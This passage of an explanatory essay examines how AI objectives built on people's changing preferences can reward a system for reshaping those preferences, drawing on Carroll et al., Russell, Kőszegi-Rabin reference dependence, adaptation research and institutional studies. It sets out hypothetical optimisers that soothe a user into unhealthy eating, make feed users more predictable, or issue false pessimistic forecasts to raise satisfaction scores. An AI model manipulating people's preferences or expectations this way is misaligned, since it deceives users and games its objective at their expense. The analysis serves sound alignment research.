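# Endogenous preferences and AI objectives: ranking histories when people's standards change along the way

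## The problem and the terms it needs

An AI system that promotes human welfare has to score outcomes by some standard, and designers usually base that standard on what people want or how they judge their own lives. These standards change over time, and the system's behaviour can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduce this difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of a woman called Alice.

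Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. She gave the first instruction for moments like this, but the second is also hers, and she may have reconsidered. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, his book on keeping AI under human control, recalls the legend of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he begged for once the Sirens sang. The sailors should clearly follow his earlier order because the song bewitched him. Alice is under no spell, so her assistant can't dismiss her later request for the same reason.

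The case gets harder when the assistant helps cause the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries leaves her more satisfied than continually encouraging her to eat well. By that measure, it should soothe her and go along with the unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the outcome would have horrified her when she made her first request. A differently trained assistant might have coaxed her into being just as content with vegetables, so we can't tell from her final contentment alone which course was better for her.

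### The terms

A *preference* is someone's ranking of one thing above another. On the day of her first request, Alice ranks salad above a burger. Economists often infer preferences from choices and call them revealed preferences. Alice's case shows a weakness in this approach, because her standing instruction reveals one ranking and her later order reveals the opposite. Russell prefers to define preferences over whole future lives, as if a person could watch two films of how their life might go and pick one. A choice between partly described options is only indirect evidence of such a preference.

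A *utility function* puts numbers on a ranking, so that whatever a person ranks higher gets a higher number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for any ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality. Whether human wants obey them is another matter, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that they often do not. Machine-learning researchers who want to infer a utility function from behaviour usually allow for mistakes by assuming that a person picks option $c$ with probability

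$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the person can expect from $c$. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the best option more and more reliably.

An *objective* is the function that designers build a system to maximise. It need not match anyone's utility function. In the second half of the story, the developers chose Alice's future satisfaction as the objective, although she had asked for help getting healthier. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the system takes in each situation, such as "refuse whenever she asks for fast food" or "reassure her whenever she worries". An *optimiser* is a system whose policy results from a search for high scores on the objective. The search may continue while the system runs, or it may have happened entirely in training, in which case the assistant only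 carries out the resulting policy. The story does not depend on the assistant intending anything in either case.

A *state*, written $s$, is a description of the world at one moment: what is in Alice's fridge, her blood pressure, the order open on her phone. A *history*, written $\xi$, is the whole sequence of states and of the system's actions $a$, together with the condition of the person who does the judging, written $\theta$:

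$$\xi = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0, s_1, \theta_1, a_1, \ldots)$$

That last ingredient is the *evaluative state*, meaning everything in a person that affects how they judge outcomes at a given time. Alice's includes her wants, her fear of illness, her beliefs about cholesterol and whether she has just had lunch. Carroll and colleagues, who call it the "cognitive state", group these together on purpose because existing methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate a want from a mood or a false belief. The methods recover how a person in that state judges things. Carroll and colleagues grant that it seems odd to call a full stomach a change of preference.

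Russell makes a finer distinction, between *updating* a preference and *changing* it. A person who tastes durian for the first time and finds out whether she likes it has updated her preferences, because she has learned something about herself. A preference changes when it shifts without such evidence, and his extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery. Alice might order fast food because she discovered on her diet that she never cared much about her health, which is an update, or because an assistant wore down her concern, which is a change. An observer would see the same order in both cases.

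The reward function $R_\theta$ scores a single step (a state, an action and the state that follows) as a person in condition $\theta$ would judge it, and $U(\xi)$ is an objective over histories. Worried Alice and soothed Alice have different reward functions, but each can judge any meal, so worried Alice can judge dinners that only soothed Alice will eat.

An *exogenous preference* is one that an analysis takes as given and that the thing being evaluated does not affect. Alice's dislike of aniseed, for example, predates the assistant and will outlast it. An *endogenous preference* comes partly from the process it is used to evaluate, as soothed Alice's contentment does when the developers cite it as proof that the assistant works. Both terms are relative to a particular process, so the same preference can be endogenous to one and exogenous to another. Alice's taste for salt, for instance,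 may be endogenous to her upbringing but exogenous to her assistant.

*Welfare* means how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers disagree about what makes it go well. On one main theory, welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, so Alice's life goes better the more she gets of what she wants. On a rival theory, welfare is good experience, and in the simplest version it is the sum of how good each moment feels. On the objective-list theory, certain goods, such as health, friendship and knowledge, improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

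AI developers mostly rely on preferences. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) traces this to economists who treat satisfied preferences as a workable proxy for welfare. Li also notes the standing objections that people can want things because they are misinformed or because they have adapted their wants to limited circumstances. Switching to another theory of welfare mostly shifts the problem rather than removing it. What feels good also depends on $\theta$, so a system that scores pleasure can still gain by changing what Alice takes pleasure in. An objective list gives her health a weight that soothing her can't reduce, but somebody has to set that weight, and a system that learns it from people's judgements depends on their evaluative states again.

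### The problem

The objective scores outcomes by people's standards. Those standards depend on the history. The optimiser's acts are part of the history.

A policy therefore determines both what happens to Alice and the evaluative state in which she will judge it. An optimiser can raise its score through either, and the score alone doesn't show which one raised it. The problem arises only when all of the premises hold. A chess program avoids it because the rules of chess fix the score, regardless of how anyone feels. A system that scored Alice's meals by a standard nothing could alter would also avoid it, as would one that recorded her meals but had no way to affect her.

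An example with invented numbers shows the gap. Suppose the assistant can choose between two policies, and each Alice scores both resulting histories out of ten.

| History | Worried Alice's score | Soothed Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps refusing, and Alice stays worried | 7 | 3 |
| The assistant soothes her, and Alice stops worrying | 1 | 9 |

An objective that uses the standard Alice starts with compares 7 with 1 and favours refusal. An objective that uses whatever standard she holds at the end compares 7 with 9 and favours soothing. (The second comparison assumes that the two Alices score on the same scale, which the story does not guarantee.) Both calculations are correct, and more data about Alice would not settle which standard to use, because the table already shows how each Alice judges the two histories. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their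 own analysis, which assumes full knowledge of how a person would judge in every evaluative state and still leaves open which of those judgements to use.

Part of this problem exists without any optimiser. People's wishes about end-of-life care often change dramatically once they fall seriously ill, and Russell points out that doctors already have to ask whether to follow the earlier or the later wishes. The problem also resembles that of weighing different people's wishes against one another. But a committee that does this does not create those people, whereas Alice's assistant helps determine the standards by which she will later judge it.

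### Where the problem comes from

Economists studied changing tastes well before AI researchers did. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker published "Notes on endogenous change of tastes" in 1971, and George Stigler and Gary Becker published "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" in 1977. Carroll and colleagues place the 1977 paper in a long argument over whether passing influences on choice count as changes of taste at all. The question matters to economics because welfare economists often judge outcomes by preferences, choices or willingness to pay so that they need not say what a good life is. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) credits this restraint with protecting pluralism, but argues that it becomes fragile when AI systems shape the preferences they observe. The paper draws on Amartya Sen (1977) and Samuel Bowles (1998) to argue that choices reflect institutions, adaptation,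 identity and power as well as welfare.

Russell warned AI researchers that an intelligent machine might set out to modify what people want "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". His example is a social media feed. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they already like, but it can also get clicks by making people more predictable, and he thinks people with extreme political views click more predictably. He writes as though this had already happened on a large scale, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

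A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, questions that last step. It accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but questions whether the systems of the time did. It argues that changing people is hard and that noise would swamp any gain in predictability, as would the much easier gain from showing people what they already want to click on. This is a fair objection to a claim about those systems, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about what a click-maximising objective rewards.

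Russell argues that machines cannot simply treat human preferences as untouchable, because a useful machine changes people's experiences and experiences change preferences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he divides the remaining difficulty into a philosophical problem, how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and a practical one, how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change preferences to make their job easier.

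Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a new discipline, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change preferences and to separate permissible change from manipulation. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of sequential decisions in which the reward function can change and the system can influence that change. They compared eight candidate objectives and concluded that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up their work and argues that the remaining difficulty is ethical, because the goal of aligning a system with a person is underdetermined until somebody says which of that person's evolving preferences should count.

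Most methods in use still set the question aside. Reward learning infers a reward function from what people choose or say. It usually fits one function to choices made at different times, which assumes that the function stayed the same in between. This assumption is convenient because the standard mathematics of sequential decisions has a place for only one reward function. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds the assumption both in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a model of people's preferences and then uses it to train the system, and in direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate model. A method that fits a single utility function to noisy choices can only represent Alice's two requests as those of someone who is erratic or nearly indifferent to what she eats, though she may be neither at any point in the story.

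## Preferences that depend on expectations and past experience

An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will probably feel that she has lost something, even if that is more than she has ever earned. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) model such reactions by making the value of an outcome depend partly on what the person expected. The model is simple enough that one can work out when an AI system would raise satisfaction more by lowering people's expectations than by improving their outcomes, if maximising satisfaction were its objective.

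### Expectations as a reference point

For a single good, a person's utility in the model is

$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + \mu\big(m(c) - m(r)\big)$$

Here $c$ is what she gets and $r$, her reference point, is what she expected to get. The term $m(c)$, which Kőszegi and Rabin call consumption utility, is the outcome's value to her regardless of what she expected. The function $\mu$ turns the gap between $m(c)$ and $m(r)$ into a sense of gain or loss. It is zero when there is no gap and steeper for losses than for gains, so losing ten hurts more than gaining ten pleases. Economists call this loss aversion, an idea from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 prospect theory.

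Economists had usually taken the reference point to be the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin replaced it with the person's recent expectations, partly because the status quo cannot explain why someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, even though neither has lost anything she owned. The reference point also changes more slowly than beliefs do. If a person has long expected $100 and learns five minutes before it is due that it isn't coming, she will correct her belief at once but still feel a loss when the money doesn't arrive.

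Some invented numbers show what this means for an optimiser. Let $m(c) = c$, and let $\mu$ count each unit of gain once and each unit of loss twice. An outcome of 50 is then worth $50 + 10 = 60$ to someone who expected 40, and $50 - 20 = 30$ to someone who expected 60. The disappointed person's utility is

$$u = c - 2(r - c) = 3c - 2r$$

so one more unit of outcome adds 3 and one unit less of expectation adds 2. If the objective is her utility, lowering her expectations is the better buy whenever it costs less than two thirds as much per unit as improving the outcome. That is an easy condition to meet when outcomes are expensive and talk is cheap. For the person who expected 40, utility is $2c - r$ and the threshold falls to one half.

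Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, with the outcome held fixed, a lower reference point makes a person happier. The result requires only that bigger gains feel better and bigger losses feel worse, so it holds with or without loss aversion.

Expectations also affect what people choose. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a woman shopping for shoes feels gains and losses in shoes and in money separately. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to her in consumption utility and the weights are the same as in the example above. If she had expected to buy the shoes, going home without them feels like a loss, and she will pay up to $150. If she had expected not to buy them, spending the money feels like a loss, and she will buy only below about $67. Kőszegi and Rabin also mention car dealers who promise a very low price, then raise it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. The dealers benefit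 from raising expectations, but an optimiser that scores satisfaction would do better by lowering them.

### Why the exploit needs a surprise

In the full model, people's expectations are correct. A person can expect to follow a plan only if she will want to follow it once she expects to. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium. If there are several, they assume she picks the one she likes best.

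This assumption removes most of the opportunity in the example. When the outcome is certain and the person foresees it, $r$ equals $c$, so the gain-loss term is zero and utility is just $m(c)$. Someone who knows she will get 50 has a utility of 50. Her utility can reach 60 only if somebody makes her believe she will get 40.

Uncertainty does not bring the opportunity back, at least not in the same form. Suppose she knows that a coin toss will give her 40 or 60. In the model, she compares whatever she gets with both possibilities, so getting 60 feels partly like a gain and getting 40 feels partly like a loss. With the same weights, her utility is 70 if she wins and 20 if she loses. Her average utility is therefore 45, whereas a certain 50 would give her 50. The gain-loss term can't raise utility on average for a loss-averse person with accurate expectations, but a system can help her by making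 her outcomes more predictable.

Making outcomes more predictable can leave her with fewer options, though. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a shopper who knows that the shoes will either be free or cost half of what they are worth to her, with equal probability. She will take them if they are free, so she gets attached to the idea of having them, and then she hates paying when they are not. If losses hurt her enough, she would be better off with no chance to buy. An optimiser could then raise her score by closing the shop, without telling her anything false.

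The equilibrium result is reassuring only to the extent that people can check what they hear. Kőszegi and Rabin call rational expectations a "largely realistic first pass". A person who gets a forecast every month from the same source, and sees how each turns out, will soon learn to discount a pessimistic one, but someone who asks an assistant about a single operation or job offer has no such record.

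Lowering expectations also does harm that the 2006 model leaves out, because the lowering is itself bad news. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) let people feel gains and losses when their beliefs about the future change, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 relative to a surprise at the moment of consumption. The person who expects 60 but will get 50 still ends up with 30 if nobody warns her. An honest warning takes away $20\gamma$ when she hears it and leaves her with $50 - 20\gamma$ in total. A false warning that she will get only 40 takes away $40\gamma$ but sets up a pleasant surprise, for a total of $60 - 40\gamma$. The lie beats the truth only if $\gamma$ is below one half. Kőszegi and Rabin knew of almost no evidence on how the effect of news varies with how far ahead of the event it arrives. But an objective that measures only her satisfaction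 at the end omits the loss she felt at the warning, and scores the lie at 60 whatever $\gamma$ is.

### Laboratory tests

If reference points are expectations, changing what people expect should change what they do, even when everything else stays the same. Experimenters have tested this mainly with trading and paid work, and the results conflict.

The trading experiments start from the endowment effect, in which people randomly given a mug tend to value it more than people not given one. Kőszegi and Rabin attribute this to the owners' expectation that they will keep their mugs. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster found support for this explanation in 2011 by varying how likely participants were to get the chance to swap. FORRT's replication database entry *Expectations as Endowments* lists one attempt to repeat their study, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classes it as a failure.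 In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) treated a mug and a pen identically except for the probability that a participant would end up owning each, and found that expectations alone reproduced none of the endowment effect.

In the work experiments, participants decide how much of a dull task to do for uncertain pay. *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* (Heffetz, 2018) reports that the original positive finding replicated only weakly in a much larger sample and did not easily generalise. Heffetz suspected that participants had understood the odds without absorbing them. The idea came from Kahneman, who told him by email in 2010 that the instructions for one such experiment were "almost ridiculously complicated" and that no psychologist would think they manipulated expectations well. Heffetz therefore had participants take part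 in repeated demonstrations of the odds. Behaviour then moved towards the theory's predictions in two trading experiments with 480 people, but not in two work experiments with 127 and 120 people.

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, offer a different explanation for the conflict. Earlier tests assumed that everyone is loss-averse, but some people are gain-seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more heavily than losses. The theory implies that gain-seeking people should respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so averaging over both groups can hide both effects.

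A work experiment with 500 people and a trading experiment with 1,024 both measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing any expectations. In the work experiment, participants chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents per row. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they transcribed. The overall chance of getting the $20 was 5% in the low condition and 45% in the high condition. This difference does not change what an extra row earns, so standard theory predicts the same effort in both conditions. But a loss-averse person who has a good chance of $20 will find small piece-rate earnings disappointing, and can reduce the disappointment by transcribing more.

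About three quarters of the participants were loss-averse and a quarter gain-seeking. In both experiments, more loss-averse people tended to respond more strongly in the predicted direction. The gain-seekers responded in the opposite direction in one experiment, as predicted. In the other, they responded in the same direction as everyone else but less strongly, which the theory does not explain. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations matter, but that other factors, such as the status quo or limited attention, probably do too. These experiments are the best evidence so far for expectation-based reference points, though they still need independent replication. Two of the researchers, Lorenz Goette and Charles Sprenger, had earlier published experiments that counted against the theory.

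Differences between people change how much an optimiser can gain by lowering expectations, but they don't remove the gain. If a person gives losses a weight of only one half, her utility when disappointed is $1.5c - 0.5r$. Lowering her expectations still raises her utility, but it is more efficient than improving the outcome only if it takes less than a third of the resources per unit.

The experiments also measure choices rather than satisfaction. Kőszegi and Rabin themselves doubt that people's reactions to gains and losses always reflect their well-being, because people may dwell on a loss that they would soon get used to.

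### Habit formation

In models of habit formation, people compare what they get with what they have recently had. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that this often gives the same result as comparing it with what they expected, because people expect what they are used to. The two comparisons differ when someone anticipates a change. An employee who learns a year ahead that her pay will fall from 60 to 50 will have adjusted her expectations long before the first smaller payslip, but 50 will still feel meagre if she is used to living on 60.

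Accurate information removes most of the exploit in the expectations model, but it gives little protection when the reference point comes from past experience. Suppose the weights are the same as before, but each period's reference point is whatever the person had in the previous one. Someone who is used to 50 and then gets 40, 50 and 60 has a total utility of $20 + 60 + 70 = 150$. If she gets 60, 50 and 40 instead, the total is $70 + 30 + 20 = 120$. The amounts are the same, and knowing the whole schedule in advance would not change either total. An optimiser that controls the timing can raise its score by holding good things back at first. A seller has the opposite incentive, because a generous trial period forms a habit and the customer then pays to avoid losing what she has got used to.

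### Hedonic adaptation

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a feeling while its cause remains. It differs from a habit, which raises the amount a person needs to feel she has enough. Adaptation dulls her feelings about what she has, but may leave her wants unchanged. Someone who has owned a good kitchen for ten years may take no special pleasure in cooking there and still refuse to trade it for the one she had before. Adaptation also differs from resignation to hardship, where a person stops wanting what she cannot have.

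Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman reported the best-known evidence in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They expected that a big win would not make people much happier, because ordinary pleasures would look dull next to the thrill of winning and the new pleasures that money buys would wear off. They compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. The accident victims rated themselves less happy than the controls, but still above the middle of the scale.

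This is weak evidence for the popular idea that people always return to the same level of happiness. With 22 people in each group, such a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference were about 0.85 of a standard deviation, which is very large for happiness research. The researchers also compared different people after the event instead of following the same people through it, so they could not rule out that the groups had differed beforehand.

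*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) had a much better design. The researchers surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a major draw, compared large-prize winners with matched controls, and registered their analysis in advance. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. Greater satisfaction with personal finances accounted for an important part of it.

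Lindqvist and colleagues, however, found significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health than on life satisfaction. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from SOFI, the Stockholm institute where Lindqvist works, explains that one question had people place themselves between extremely unhappy and extremely happy, while another asked how satisfied they were with their lives "all in all". The mental-health index covered such things as anxiety, sleep and concentration. The wording of the questions matters because a person can judge that her life has improved without feeling much better from day to day. An optimiser that scores happiness would therefore assign the same prize a lower value than one that scores life satisfaction.

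Adaptation to misfortune is incomplete too. Household panel surveys interview the same people year after year, so researchers can compare their life satisfaction before and after something goes wrong. It often stays lower for years after disability or long unemployment. People do adapt, but how far depends on what happened to them and on which question the interviewer asks.

### Preference, belief and feeling

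A year after asking her assistant to keep her away from fast food, Alice might order a burger without worrying. She may have changed her mind about a fact. Perhaps she thinks her last blood test came back clear, in which case she still ranks health above burgers and would go back to salad if she learned that the clinic had mixed up the samples. Or only her feelings may have changed. She knows her results and would still choose the healthier life if she compared the two directly, but after a year the diagnosis no longer frightens her, so she gives in more easily. Or her preference may have changed. She knows her results, has thought about them calmly, and now cares more about enjoying her food than about a few extra years.

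All three belong to her evaluative state, and her order would be the same in each case. *Constructive Alignment* partly separates them by giving preferences and beliefs their own variables, which influence each other over time. Both variables are hidden, so a system has to infer them from what a person does and says. Correcting the mistake about the blood test should undo a change of belief, and asking Alice to compare whole lives when no burger is on offer should reveal whether she still ranks them as before. A persuasive assistant could influence her answer, so neither test is foolproof.

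Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper is harder to classify. Her expectations can raise the most she will pay for the shoes from $67 to $150, but the shoes are worth $100 to her throughout. An economist who holds that tastes never really change would point to the constant $100, while one who defines preferences by choices would say that her preferences changed with her expectations. The disagreement matters for a system that learns from purchases. If she paid $140, the system would infer that the shoes are worth at least $140 to her, even though much of that price reflects her dread of going home without them.

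## Preferences that depend on norms, institutions and identity

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the shopper judges what she gets against her own expectations of what she would take home. But people also judge outcomes by standards they share with neighbours, colleagues or compatriots, such as ideas about what is fair or what work suits someone like them. They pick up many of these standards from the institutions they live under, so changing an institution can change how a whole population ranks the same outcomes.

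### How institutions shape what people value

Economists have mostly studied how markets allocate goods among people whose tastes come from elsewhere. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that markets, firms and schools also help form those tastes, and described five ways they do so. He uses "preference" broadly, for anything lasting in a person that explains her choices, including values, habits and ways of reading a situation. He also gives a test for telling a changed preference from a reaction to changed incentives. If an institution has formed a preference, that preference should still explain what people do in other settings, where the institution's rewards are absent.

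Framing is one channel, but it does badly on this test. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had one person propose how to divide $10 with another. Proposers offered significantly less when they had earned the role in a trivia quiz and the instructions described the division as an "exchange". Bowles concludes that market-like settings bring out self-regarding behaviour already in people's repertoire, without making them more selfish. He knew of no evidence that such choices persist once the framing is gone. Carpenter's (2005) experiment in *Endogenous Social Preferences* points to a somewhat stronger effect. Market competition encouraged opportunism, as expected, but the market itself also made participants less concerned about others.

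Rewards can also weaken an existing motive. William Upton offered money to some of 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among people whose past donations showed strong motivation, those offered money were substantially less likely to donate. Psychologists have found similar effects from close supervision and imposed deadlines, so the effect isn't specific to money.

Institutions affect norms by changing which reputations are worth having. In Thailand, wholesale buyers can check the quality of rice on the spot and trade it impersonally. They can't judge the quality of raw rubber when they buy it, so rubber traders depend on personal relationships and trust. Bowles argues that trustworthiness and generosity spread where people deal with each other repeatedly and know how each other has behaved in the past, and that brief, anonymous market dealings remove both conditions.

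The evidence on work comes closest to passing his test. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were experimenting with redesigned jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. The pattern was significant in eight of the nine groups he examined. Employers weren't rewarding workers for what they did in their free time, so it looks as though the effects of work carried over into the rest of their lives.

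The last channel is upbringing. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that they could predict fairly accurately from a society's economy whether it pressed its children towards compliance or assertion. In modern economies, much of this upbringing takes place in schools, which expose children to teachers and values from outside their families.

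Bowles concedes that few of these effects have evidence that would convince "a confirmed skeptic". Much of the evidence is correlational, and he says researchers know little about how people acquire their preferences or how long they keep them once the original setting is gone.

### Day-care fines

In 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly selected centres began to charge parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, so the fine was small. At the start of week 17, the centres dropped it without explanation. Averaging the results over the centres gives these numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

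| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled when parents were fined for it and stayed high after the fine was removed. If the parents' preferences and beliefs had both been fixed, they would have come late less often during the fine and gone back to their old habits afterwards.

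Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In the first, only beliefs change. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could fear that the manager would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling their child. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that the manager was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They still knew this after the fine was removed, so even perfectly selfish parents with constant preferences would have behaved the same way.

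In the second explanation, the fine changed the norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, but now saw it as a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that their data cannot refute either explanation. The second is better known, and *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, summarises the original study in those terms.

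So the study does not establish that anyone's preferences changed. It followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, and only at the same centres, where whatever they had learned about the manager still applied. A French city later fined late parents and got the opposite result, but this does not show whether preferences changed either, because the city's policy differed in two ways. The city justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, which should have protected the norm. It also kept the power to exclude a child, which should have stopped parents from believing that a fine was the worst penalty they faced.

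A laboratory experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which Bowles describes, gives better evidence of a change in motives. Groups of five decided how much to contribute to a common pot. Some groups played by ordinary rules, under which contributing is costly to the individual, and others by special rules that made contributing the selfish choice. After eight rounds, all the groups played seven more by the ordinary rules. Among the groups that could talk before each round, those that had started with the special rules now contributed significantly less than the others, and questionnaires showed that fairness guided them less. There was no manager to learn about, but participants may have come to expect less of one another, so the experiment doesn't entirely rule out a change in beliefs as the explanation.

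### East and West Germans after reunification

Germany's division lasted long enough to test for deeper changes. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007) compared what East and West Germans wanted from the state after 45 years under different systems. They used a household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people needing care. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". The sample had about 11,400 responses from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans. The researchers classified people by where they had lived before reunification.

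East Germans favoured the state more, even after the researchers controlled for income, education, employment and other characteristics. In 1997, the gap was roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on the policy area. It was larger among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism.

These respondents had lived under West German institutions for at least seven years, so they were not just reporting what the old regime expected. But a difference in factual beliefs accounts for part of the gap. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were much more likely to think that social conditions determine how people's lives turn out. Someone who believes this has a reason to want more public support even if she cares no more about the poor than a West German does. They also found evidence that East Germans had become used to a state that provided for them, which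 is closer to a change of preference.

The survey measures what people say they want without stating what it would cost them. When other researchers had Germans choose between packages that included the taxes needed to fund them, East Germans seemed to want more redistribution but were not willing to pay more for it.

Researchers also dispute whether communism caused the difference. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that the areas on either side of the later border already differed on many social and economic measures before the Second World War. The war and the occupying forces then affected the two sides differently, and the fifth of the eastern population that left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 was far from a random sample. If the people who left disliked state intervention, those who stayed would have favoured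 it more than West Germans did, even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated the point about migration. They argued that if the gap were due only to who had left, individuals' views would not converge, but the same people's views moved closer together between 1997 and 2002. They calculated that, at a constant pace, the gap would almost disappear within 20 to 40 years. About two thirds of this would come from individuals changing their minds and a third from younger generations replacing older ones.

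But when the survey questions were repeated in 2017, East Germans still favoured the state more than West Germans did in every area, and individuals had on average converged no further since 2002. Young people born after reunification to eastern parents also favoured the state more than those with western parents, wherever they lived. The differences therefore look more durable than the original paper suggested. However, the lack of further convergence also weakens the paper's reply about migration, because selective migration would produce a gap that stops closing. The age pattern and the early convergence remain good evidence that the regime had some effect, but it is still unclear how much of that effect was on preferences and how much was on beliefs about why people are poor.

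### Ultimatum games in small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this should offer almost nothing. In experiments with university students, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often turn down low offers.

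Bowles ended his 1998 survey by asking for such experiments in societies with different kinds of economy. He, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others then ran them in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, mostly for stakes worth at least a day's local wages, and published their first results in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who rejected almost no offers, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often offered more than half and often rejected such offers. The anthropologists linked this to local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates a burdensome obligation.

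Groups made higher offers when their members bought and sold more in markets or gained more by cooperating with people outside the family. Together, these two features of a group's economy accounted for about two thirds of the variation in average offers. Individual traits such as age, sex and wealth explained very little, which suggests that players were applying a standard shared by their group.

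High offers alone are poor evidence about preferences. A proposer may be generous only because she believes that responders will reject low offers. As Bowles points out, rejections are better evidence, because a responder who turns down money in a one-off game gives up a certain gain whatever she believes about others. Different rejection rates are therefore evidence of different values, or at least of different ways of seeing the game. Players did look for familiar institutions in the games they played. The Orma of Kenya called a related game about contributing to a common pool the *harambee* game, after the local practice of collecting money for projects such as schools. An Orma player may have the same underlying preferences as a Machiguenga player but see the experiment as a different kind of situation.

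The study covers only 15 societies and did not randomly assign economies to them, so it can't show that markets made anyone fairer. It does count against the simple claim that markets make people selfish. The Hoffman experiment and the study of small-scale societies suggest opposite effects, perhaps because a market-like frame can make people bargain harder in the moment, while years of trading with strangers teach people to treat them fairly.

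### Identity in the utility function

Norms often apply to people of a certain kind. *Constructive Alignment* treats identity as a layer of preference of its own, made up of long-term commitments to acting in keeping with who one takes oneself to be. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton had put this idea into a utility function in "Economics and Identity" (2000). Person $j$'s utility is

$$U_j = U_j(a_j, a_{-j}, I_j), \qquad I_j = I_j(a_j, a_{-j};\, c_j, \epsilon_j, P)$$

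Here $a_j$ stands for her acts, $a_{-j}$ for everyone else's, and $I_j$ for her self-image. Her self-image depends on the social categories she assigns herself and others to ($c_j$), on how well her characteristics fit the ideal of her category ($\epsilon_j$), and on the prescriptions for how people in each category should behave ($P$). She loses utility when she breaks the prescriptions for her category. She may also lose utility when somebody else breaks theirs, and may then accept a loss to punish the offender and restore her self-image.

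An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a ranking. Leaving identity aside, a woman would get 10 from working in a garage and 7 from working in an office, and a man who already works in the garage gets 10 from his job. If both see garage work as men's work, she loses 4 in self-image by taking the garage job, and he loses 3 when a woman does the same job as him.

| | Garage work counts as men's work | Garage work counts as anyone's work |
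|---|---|---|
| She takes the garage job | Her 6, him 7, total 13 | Her 10, him 10, total 20 |
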